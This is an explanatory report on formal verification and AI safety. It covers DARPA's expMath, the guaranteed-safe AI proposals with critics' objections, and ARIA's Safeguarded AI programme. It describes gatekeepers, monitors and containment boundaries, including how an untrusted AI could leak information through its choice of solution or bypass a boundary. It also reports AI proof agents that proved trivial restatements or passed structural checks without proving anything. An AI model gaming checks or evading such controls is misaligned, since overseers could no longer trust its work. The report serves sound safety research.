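# DARPA's expMath and AI safety: formal verification and provable guarantees

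## What expMath funds and how it bears on safety

Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) is a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky, long-range technology for the US military. It aims to build an AI "co-author" for research mathematics that would propose the intermediate steps of a proof, prove them, and translate between ordinary mathematical writing and languages in which a computer can check every line. Although DARPA did not design expMath as a safety programme, it is relevant to AI safety because several safety proposals require an AI system or its output to come with a mathematical proof, and writing such proofs by hand takes experts a long time.

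### Specifications, proof assistants and kernels

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, usually a program, meets a precisely written requirement, called the specification. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody thought to test. But it covers only what is in the specification, and it is easy to leave something out.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes as the specification "the output is in order". A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no two items out of order. One could prove the program correct, the proof would be perfectly valid, and the program would be useless. So the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. (Without that last phrase, a program could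 turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.) For an input x and an output y, the full specification is:

- yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every pair of neighbouring positions in y;
- every value occurs in y exactly as often as it occurs in x.

These conditions specify what the program must output but not how it computes it. A program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds the right one also meets them, though with thirty numbers it could run for longer than the age of the universe. If speed matters, the specification has to include a speed requirement.

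A sensible sorting program takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place in a list that is already in order. Proving the program correct is easier with a lemma, a smaller statement proved first. Here the lemma is that inserting an item into an ordered list, just before the first item at least as large, keeps the list in order and adds exactly that item. Finding the right lemma takes most of the thought, and the rest of the proof is short. The program starts with an empty list, which is in order, and each insertion keeps it in order, however many items there are.

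A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which people write proofs like this one so that a computer can check every step. A small trusted part of the software, called the kernel, applies a fixed set of logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof. If the kernel is sound, it will not accept a proof of a false theorem, even if there are errors in the rest of the software or in an AI that wrote the proof. In this report, a computer-checked proof is one that a kernel has accepted.

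Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a proof has twenty steps, with ten plausible moves at each step, a checker goes through twenty steps, while someone searching blindly faces 10²⁰ possible sequences. Mathematicians and AI systems don't search blindly, and serious proofs are far longer, but checking is still much easier. This makes an unreliable AI usable, because the AI can guess and the kernel can reject the bad guesses. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried this on unsolved problems. Their best agent settled 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and running Lean on it, matched the Erdős results but cost more on the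 hardest problems. A success rate below 3% on the Erdős problems would be a serious defect if human referees had to pick out the correct proofs from plausible but wrong ones, but the kernel rejects wrong proofs, so a failed attempt only costs money.

Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that automated proof-checkers also let mathematicians split up the work on a problem by breaking it into small chunks, solving them separately and reassembling them with confidence in every piece. DARPA wants a machine to do something close to this.

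### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), on 30 April 2025, though a later, amended copy is dated 3 March. DARPA hypothesizes that automating abstraction will speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude. By "abstraction" it mostly means lemmas, a word it uses loosely to include propositions and definitions. The best lemmas are general enough for mathematicians to use on other problems.

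DARPA sees two bottlenecks in mathematical research. Mathematicians break problems into lemmas by hand, relying on experience, and then prove the lemmas, which is slow and error-prone. For example, Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took more than a year to repair. Lean could help in principle, but someone has to translate the mathematics into it. According to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*, an expert needs between a day and several weeks to formalise one page.

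The programme therefore pays some teams to automate decomposition into lemmas and translation in both directions between natural language and a proof assistant's language. Translation into the formal language is called autoformalisation, and DARPA calls the two-way version "auto(in)formalization". Other teams build the tests. No organisation may do both, so none tests its own tools.

In DARPA's proposed test, an examiner removes one or more lemmas from a research paper. The AI has to work out what is missing, or find an equivalent, then formalise it, prove it and state the proof in ordinary language. In the sorting example, the examiner would remove the statement about inserting an item and see whether the AI could recover it. The evaluation teams must also make sure that some of the lemmas are absent from the AI's training data, which is difficult because the lemmas come from published papers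 and textbooks.

The test is clever because it covers choosing a lemma as well as proving it. It is easier than research, though, because the rest of the paper is a large hint and the examiner already knows that a useful lemma fills the gap.

DARPA's targets for the builders are to predict and prove the lemmas correctly in 90% of evaluation problems and to cut solution time a hundredfold compared with a graduate student working by hand. The material ranges from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers. DARPA told applicants for the testing role to cover three fields in particular, each with a famous problem: partial differential equations (Navier–Stokes), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis) and computational complexity (P versus NP). The programme lasts 36 months, with an evaluation every six. DARPA strongly encourages open-source development under liberal licences and considers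 a proposal's intellectual property terms when making awards.

DARPA told applicants in its *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that evaluations would focus on fully automated systems, and that it wanted human subjects only to help establish that the AI is faster than people. How mathematicians and AI work together was out of scope.

### The teams and their first results

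DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on 21 March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). The UCLA project, ALPHA, has $5 million over three years, and its members include the Fields medallist Terence Tao. It covers every step from choosing lemmas to checking proofs in Lean and Isabelle. Tao thinks that decomposing and formalising proofs at scale could create many new uses for the existing mathematical literature (quoted in UCLA Mathematics' *UCLA Research Team Signs $5M Contract with DARPA for AI Research*).

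The University of Maryland and MIT share $2.6 million for a project called GENIUS. The researchers want to record how experts reason, including failed attempts, and turn the record into training material, according to Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*. A New York University team is working on translation between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use to write papers.

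UC Irvine and the University of Southern California have another $2.6 million for measurement. UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI* describes a plan to bring about 20 mathematicians together for four days twice a year, give them AI tools and unsolved problems, and watch whether they make progress. Using unsolved problems partly addresses the worry about deleted lemmas, since none of the participants know the answers.

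No results from the six-monthly evaluations appear to be public as of early December 2026. The programme's public output consists of tools and some mathematics. The most informative is Lea, an NYU tool that lets a mathematician steer an AI agent while it writes a Lean proof. Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) report one case study in *Lea*. A mathematician outlined an argument about partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers) in a few chat messages. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Lea turned the outline into a complete Lean proof over three sessions and 38 sub-agent runs. The mathematician sent 28 messages, most of them to approve a definition or an approach.

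One sub-agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. A kernel accepts such a proof because it is valid, even though it proves the wrong statement. This is the same problem as in the empty list example. Patel and colleagues mention a worse case from another system, in which a run passed every structural check but established no mathematical result.

In response, they separate several claims that people tend to confuse. Lea labels a proof "formalized" when Lean processes the file and finds no placeholder where an argument should be. It labels a proof "verified" only if the proof passes the kernel again, proves the statement the user set, and rests only on approved axioms (statements taken as true without proof). Even then, the Lean statement may not express what the author meant. Only a mathematician can assign the final label, "audited", after reading the statement,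 and the label lapses if anything it depends on changes.

Theo, the autoformalisation system in *Beyond the Library* (2026), uses AI agents to translate the Lean statement back into English and look for discrepancies with the original. This should catch some mistakes, but the comparison is a language model's judgement and doesn't prove that the two match. Theo also takes results from earlier papers as labelled axioms, so its theorems depend on those results being correct.

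One case study is weak evidence about DARPA's 90% target, and Patel and colleagues offer no controlled comparison with rival tools. Mathematicians are using Lea, though. Eduardo Teixeira, an Oklahoma State mathematician on the NYU team, and his co-authors used it to check several proofs in *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), then verified its output themselves. This practice fits a survey that Patel and colleagues cite, in which 81.7% of students and researchers wanted full or partial human control over formalisation, but it fits less well with a programme that scores full automation.

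### Where safety comes in

DARPA justifies expMath on national security grounds, and that part of the solicitation mentions AI safety briefly, twice. One mention is in a list of hard problems that better mathematics might help solve, which includes "faster, safer, and more effective AI algorithms". "Faster" and "more effective" describe capability, not safety. The list also includes climate models, quantum computing and faster factoring of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Much present-day encryption depends on semiprimes being hard to factor.

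In the other mention, DARPA calls for AI models that can "provably enforce consistency with natural language documentation", which it considers necessary for meeting software, manufacturing, legal and ethical requirements. This is quite close to what some safety researchers want, which is to formalise a rule written in prose and prove that a system follows it. But none of the programme's metrics measures this ability. DARPA judges proposals on scientific and technical merit, contribution to its mission and realistic costs, in that order, and safety appears under none of them. When asked whether applications such as software verification would count in evaluating proposals or techniques, DARPA said no. It has funded proofs about software before, in its HACMS programme, but expMath is for pure mathematics.

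The UCLA, Maryland, NYU and Irvine teams don't present their projects as AI safety work either. Maryland comes closest, briefly mentioning algorithms for verifying software in aircraft, hospitals and self-driving cars. Some mathematicians do want their field involved in safety. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends partnerships between universities, industry and government to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety, though the recommendation doesn't mention expMath.

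expMath and safety are therefore linked by shared techniques. If AI can turn a page of mathematics into Lean, it may be able to do the same for a page of engineering requirements, and an AI that finds the right lemmas for a theorem may find them for a program. Both abilities would reduce the work needed for verification, but DARPA has chosen not to test whether they carry over from mathematics. Proving that an AI system is safe would also require a specification of what "safe" means, which no expMath team has to supply.

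Another DARPA programme, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), studies AI systems themselves. It tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is capable of, and when and why the capability will or will not appear. DARPA (2024) opened the call for proposals on 4 June 2024. In announcing the programme, DARPA objected that evaluators quiz AI systems as they would a person, with no reason to think the answers would hold up under even a simple rewording of the questions. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework for AIQ, in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

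AIQ is closer to safety than expMath is, but the guarantees it seeks concern performance, and a system that reliably does what its makers measured could still do harm with that ability. Those guarantees are also some way off. In a talk reviewing AIQ after its first year, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Patrick Shafto, who manages expMath, said that evaluators still rely almost entirely on experiments and so cannot guarantee, or even predict, how a model will perform in use.

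AI developed outside the programme has made expMath's premise out of date. DARPA's *expMath* describes a "wide gap" between the best AI and research in pure mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that by early December the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude had posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

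## The guaranteed-safe AI proposals and their critics

A kernel rejects a false proof whether the AI that wrote it made a mistake or meant to deceive. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, based a plan for controlling AI on this fact in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at nearly every mental task, and they expected some of it to be hostile or used by hostile people.

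### Code that carries its own proof

The plan has three steps. First, AI discovers how to do a job, for example by training a neural network to route power through an electricity grid. Second, AI rewrites what the network has learned as ordinary code and attaches a proof that the code meets a specification, such as that no power line ever carries more than its limit. Computer scientists call the result proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Third, a global industry standard requires hardware and operating systems to block any code that lacks a valid proof, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater.

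The rewriting is necessary because nobody can read the billions of numbers in a large neural network as a program. A language model could write the code directly, or a second AI could study the trained network and work out its algorithm, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro think the rewriting would not reduce performance. In their view, neural networks are unusually good at learning, but once the learning is over, ordinary code can do the same work just as fast. Nobody has yet rewritten anything like a large language model this way. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that only an AGI may be able to turn its own knowledge into code, and that by then it could be too late.

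People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. AI could write the code and the proof but never the proof checker, which can be very short: the one for Metamath, an older proof system, takes about 300 lines of Python. The AI's aims would not affect the result of the check, because the checker uses only the code, the proof and the specification.

This is true, but the AI still chooses which valid solution to hand over. In the sorting example, only one output meets the specification, so an untrusted AI asked to sort a list can only return the right list or fail. If the task is to write a sorting program, there are infinitely many correct answers, and some might leak information through how long they take to run. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one. The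 AI can then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. If uniqueness is too strict a requirement, one can limit the number of acceptable answers instead. Choosing one of 1,024 answers, for example, conveys at most 10 bits. But most engineering problems have far more acceptable answers than that.

The plan would also put secure chips in drones, laboratories and DNA synthesisers. The chips would check a set of formal conditions before each action and erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with the chips. If terrorists tried to make a virus, the design software would not produce anything it could not prove safe for humans, the synthesiser would not make the virus and the drones would not spread it.

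### The argument from Gödel

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem). Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

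For a finite machine this is correct, and it doesn't need Gödel. One could list every state the machine can reach and check each one. If all are safe, the list is a proof. Otherwise it contains a violation. But the list may be far too long to write out. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Much shorter proofs often exist, as with the sorting program, where a few lines cover lists of every length. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof, so a system without a known proof may still be safe.

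A violation can be just as hard to find. For example, the claim "no stranger will ever open this lock" has no proof for an electronic lock with a 256-bit key. The claim is false, because a stranger could guess the key. Guessing it would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average, so people sensibly rely on such locks anyway.

Tegmark and Omohundro know that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, and hope AI will cope by splitting proofs into parts. If a proof involves 100 yes-or-no choices, a blind search faces 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁰. Searching two halves of 50 choices each involves only 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about 2 × 10¹⁵. But splitting the proof requires knowing what statement to prove at the halfway point. DARPA pays the expMath teams to automate finding such statements, called lemmas.

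Even a short proof covers only what the axioms describe. If they describe memory as bits that keep their values until the program changes them, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who flips bits by interfering with the chip.

Theorists have since proved limits of another kind. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), any fixed, sound verification system will fail on some individual cases, however much computing power it has, because they contain more information than the system can describe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) contains an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers, which let an AI system's output take effect only after it passes verification. Results like these depend on programs with no limit on memory or running time, so they don't contradict the point about finite machines. They also weaken the proposals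 only slightly, because a gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs is less useful but no less safe, and engineers can design programs to be easy to verify.

### World model, specification and verifier

A year after Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, they and 15 others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). Under this framework, the neural network can remain a black box instead of being turned into readable code, as long as something checks what the AI proposes to do. The paper uses the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for any approach that gives an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee derived from three components.

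The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would describe how the load on each line changes when a switch opens. Without it, one could still forbid particular commands, but not their effects. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, perhaps that no line exceeds its limit and hospitals keep their supply. Without the condition about hospitals, the AI could meet the specification by cutting off everyone's power. The verifier establishes how far the AI's plan meets the specification, according to the world model.

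Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics; 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
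| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges; 2: plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic in which neural networks supply some concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–2: ad hoc or standardised tests | 3–5: randomised and adversarial automated tests; 6–7: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: tests with known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero; 10: the same, with a proof that people can read |

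Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At level 7, engineers know that their tests would eventually cover everything, but they need level 8 to know how much remains untested when they stop. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the checker, not the proof.

A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is flawless, but the simulator may be wrong about the world. Developers can mix levels within a system, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and people loosely.

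In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates software from C, an old language in which memory errors are common, into Rust, which prevents many of them. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one in the respects that matter and free of specified kinds of security hole. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The verifier must show that the translation meets the specification for every permitted input. A correct translation will still reproduce mistakes in the old program's logic, such as paying the wrong person.

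This is close to the ideal case. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), the gap between requirements, models and reality becomes easier to manage when an authoritative document fixes the intent, a formal interface limits the relevant world, or an existing program shows the right behaviour. Here the gap is easier to manage mainly because of the old program. Dalrymple and colleagues' other examples are much harder. Their medical diagnosis agent needs a model of the human body, and their system for stabilising the climate needs a model of how the climate responds to interventions.

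### What better theorem provers would change

Automated theorem proving belongs in the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to do most of the specialised work of writing proofs. They describe a training method from one of the co-authors, Christian Szegedy, who proposed it in 2020. It trains a translator and a prover together:

1. Language models extract definitions and theorems from the mathematical and computer science literature.
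2. The translator turns them into formal statements. It learns at first from a small set of human-checked translations, and from translating statements back and forth and comparing the results.
3. The prover, trained at first on existing formal proofs, tries to prove each statement, sometimes with the original informal proof as a guide.
4. If the proof checker accepts a proof, and the formal statement is as useful for proving other results as the original was, the translation counts as correct.
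5. The translator trains on the successful translations and the prover on the successful proofs, and the cycle repeats.

The usefulness test in step 4 matters because a bad translation can be easier to prove than a good one. For example, one of Lea's sub-agents proved a trivial restatement. But a useful statement can still differ in meaning from the original, so the test doesn't guarantee a faithful translation.

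Dalrymple and colleagues also thought such a prover would be fairly safe to train, since its knowledge would be limited to mathematics and computer science and its actions to a library of formal facts. Developers often haven't limited their provers this way. Lea, for example, runs on a general-purpose model.

Theorem provers have improved so much that the labour of writing proofs is now a much weaker reason to dismiss guaranteed-safe AI, at least for software. In early 2025 Ammann cited as evidence of progress a rise in success rates from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems. By early December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, Levent Alpöge and Claude had posted their Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with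 modelling and specification, which he considered the hardest parts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests that AI coding agents could make formal verification practical at scale, but warns that verification cannot eliminate every risk.

Dickson's doubt about modelling and specification is harder to answer. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest pieces of a world model and look for surprising cases that a specification allows, with people auditing the result. This should help, but a theorem prover can't establish whether the finished model is true. A better prover would help indirectly, because engineers often simplify a model to keep the proofs manageable and could then leave more detail in.

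### The gap between model and world

Dickson's central objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of internal design errors. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed.

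Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models can be wrong, and give a simple formula for the consequences. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. If someone has proved a policy (a rule for choosing actions) safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.905. If the grid controller acts once a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. After 10,000 steps, a little under three hours, the figure is 0.368. Being 99% sure of 1,000 safe steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

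The real system may do better, because many modelling errors are harmless. But a perfect theorem prover would not raise the 0.905, since the calculation already assumes a valid proof. The value of ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world. Evidence from ordinary operation may be misleading if an attacker, or the AI itself, looks for situations where the model fails.

Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. If it predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is correct whether the temperature is 12 or 49. A sound overapproximation is a model that allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps for much that it never would, so anything proved safe in the model is safe in reality. Using such a model also reduces the need for exact data about starting conditions, which Dickson thought would be unobtainable for most AI threats.

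This looseness can make a system too cautious to be useful. A model in which pedestrians can run in any direction at 13 metres per second is sound, because nobody runs that fast. A car that stays clear of every point such a pedestrian could reach will not hit anyone it has detected, but it will hardly move in a busy street. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

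Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But as Ammann points out, the simulation had no certified limit on its error. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough for table tennis, where a mistake only loses a point, so it doesn't settle the matter.

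Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be so, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. An AI could also do great damage without predicting the consequences accurately.

#### DNA synthesis

The two sides disagree most sharply about DNA. Dickson doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, and argues that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

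Ammann answers with a looser model. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and find no pair that lets the virus in, without simulating a body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for an overapproximation. But Ammann admits that the wider defence system she builds on this test is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, so it wouldn't rule out harm from toxins.

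Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on the same article. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would have to be provably unable to make anything else. This is far more feasible because the proof would concern a machine and a list rather than human biology. It would also guarantee much less than the 2023 paper's proposal, in which design software would have to prove its products safe for humans. Safety for humans would instead depend on the board's judgement, which could be wrong.

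#### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds makes this criticism more generally. He argues that proving a system safe relative to a world model moves the problem rather than solving it, because the developer must still convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing specific threats and examining each one directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators and critics can challenge them. This is a real advantage over a test suite with unstated assumptions, but it does not make the assumptions true, and recent work mostly supports Hatfield-Dodds on this point. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* likewise argues that learned world models still need checking against reality. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163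 works, adds that even accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates. In the other direction, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods for learning simplified models with measurable error, which would at least provide an estimate of ε.

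Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verification tools are far from being able to verify the numbers inside even a small language model. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but their proposals don't depend on verifying those numbers, because the gatekeeper checks only the AI's proposed actions.

#### Monitors and fallback controllers

Since the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs of error while the system runs. If observations stop matching the model's predictions, a simpler and more trustworthy controller takes over. This controller may have to do more than switch the AI off, because a self-driving car at speed needs something to bring it to a stop.

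Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to check, a couple of steps ahead, that the fallback controller could still rescue the system, rather than prove that the advanced AI will be safe indefinitely. If the AI's next moves would put the grid beyond rescue, the fallback controller takes over first.

Looking only a short way ahead makes the proofs easier but does not by itself reduce the risk. With ε = 0.0001, 100 steps are safe with probability at least 0.990. Over ten such periods in a row, that lower bound falls back to 0.905, unless the monitor catches errors along the way. The fallback controller must also work in the real world, and it cannot undo some harms, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of a file.

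Hatfield-Dodds likes run-time monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and a monitor checks whether it still is. He has a point about the word "guarantee", which suggests more than a conditional promise.

### Narrower guarantees

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the urgent need for guarantees on advanced AI when they argue that their work is important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied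 that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research agency, was already funding projects to test it.

Omohundro would deal with the mismatch by restricting the AI to accepting formal problems and returning solutions with proofs. He claims such an AI could solve any problem people want solved. But most of what people ask of AI has no formal statement, and Hatfield-Dodds expects less restricted systems to outcompete such tools. Hatfield-Dodds adds that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Better theorem provers would make the restricted tools more capable, but wouldn't stop people from using less restricted ones.

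A newer and less ambitious proposal, *Containment Verification* (2026), describes guarantees about the software that surrounds an AI agent, meant to hold whatever the agent's aims. Every action must pass through a verified boundary, which permits or blocks it according to formal rules. This avoids the need to model the human body or the economy. However, the proof covers a mathematical model of the boundary, not the Python program that runs, and it guarantees nothing if the agent can bypass the boundary.

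A proof can also succeed only because the safety rule never applies. "The agent opens no secret file without permission" is trivially true in a model with no secret files, so *Containment Verification* calls for an extra check that each rule applies to something that can happen. The rules are also limited to what can be expressed in terms of actions and the system's state. They could stop an agent from emailing a confidential document, but not from telling a convincing lie in a message it has permission to send.

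## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and verified software

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled on DARPA, set out to build a gatekeeper like the one Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Dalrymple ran the programme, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million in funding and ends in late 2027. The programme's aims have changed a good deal since 2024, and its newest grants pay for proofs that ordinary software is secure.

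### How the programme changed

The plan was to use advanced AI to build a gatekeeper for one job at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Other AI agents would then do the job within agreed limits, as ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) explains. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024).

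ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. For machine learning, it planned to give one non-profit organisation a grant of £18 million to develop the AI skills the gatekeeper needed. It cancelled the grant close to the application deadline of 1 October 2025 and moved the money to its work on tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that future models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

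This forecast has held up well, since general-purpose models now write long Lean proofs. But it leaves the programme dependent on models that other organisations train. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026, acknowledges this in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). A proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but the amount of useful work people get from an AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. One of Ammann's open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

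ARIA had also funded early work on applications outside computing. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. These projects will run to their scheduled end, but ARIA dropped the larger round that was to follow. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way than a general-purpose chatbot to give people access to powerful AI. The demonstration would have mattered most if developers had kept the riskiest models off the open market, but ARIA concluded that they would not.

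Ammann also gives a political reason for the programme's turn to making society more resilient. ARIA had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

Unlike a gatekeeper, which restrains a particular AI, a verified firewall reduces the damage an attacker could do with an AI. It works even if other countries and companies don't agree to anything. But the change means ARIA may never find out whether a useful, trustworthy world model of a power grid is feasible, which Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagreed about. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy and transport as the tools mature.

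### The toolkit

ARIA wants large numbers of AI agents to write models, specifications and proofs together, while people decide what the proofs should be about. This requires a language, somewhere to store the work and a way for people to inspect it.

The language has to describe very different things at once. A power grid, for instance, involves switches that are open or closed, currents that vary continuously and weather that is partly random. Engineers have a separate mathematical notation for each, and ARIA's theorists are looking for a common foundation. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Specifications in the new language could, for example, limit how much likelier an AI's plan is to cause harm than doing nothing. The limit would be relative because an AI that helps to run a hospital could never meet an absolute limit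 of zero deaths.

ARIA wants a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Many agents could try different routes to a proof in parallel, and the database would keep their failed attempts as well as their successes. The user interface would show people surprising cases and hidden assumptions so they can correct a specification before anyone relies on it. ARIA set aside £14.2 million for both the database and the interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

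A smaller part of the work concerns institutions. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people affected should have a say. A regulator also needs a way to check that a proof applies to the system the company is selling, not another version.

### Build, prove, attack

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), starts from the fact that AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. ARIA argues that this imbalance comes from the way people build software. If a program is proven to behave only as its designers intended, it has no flaws for an attacker to find.

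The argument applies only to attacks that work by sending data to a program. ARIA excludes attackers who trick staff, compromise a supplier, exploit a badly configured system or measure physical signals from a chip. It estimates that the attacks the argument covers account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. So even perfect proofs about all the world's software would leave more than half of the damage, and some attackers would switch to the methods that still worked.

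ARIA planned to give each building team £2.5–3.5 million. It expected each team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week sprint. Over seven sprints, that could reach £1.4 million, close to half the grant, so AI is supposed to do a large share of the work.

A team spends six weeks of each sprint building a component and proving its security. An independent red team, which can watch throughout, then has a week to try to break the component. In the last week the builders study the red team's report and choose a harder target. The builders own the software they write but must publish the specifications and proofs.

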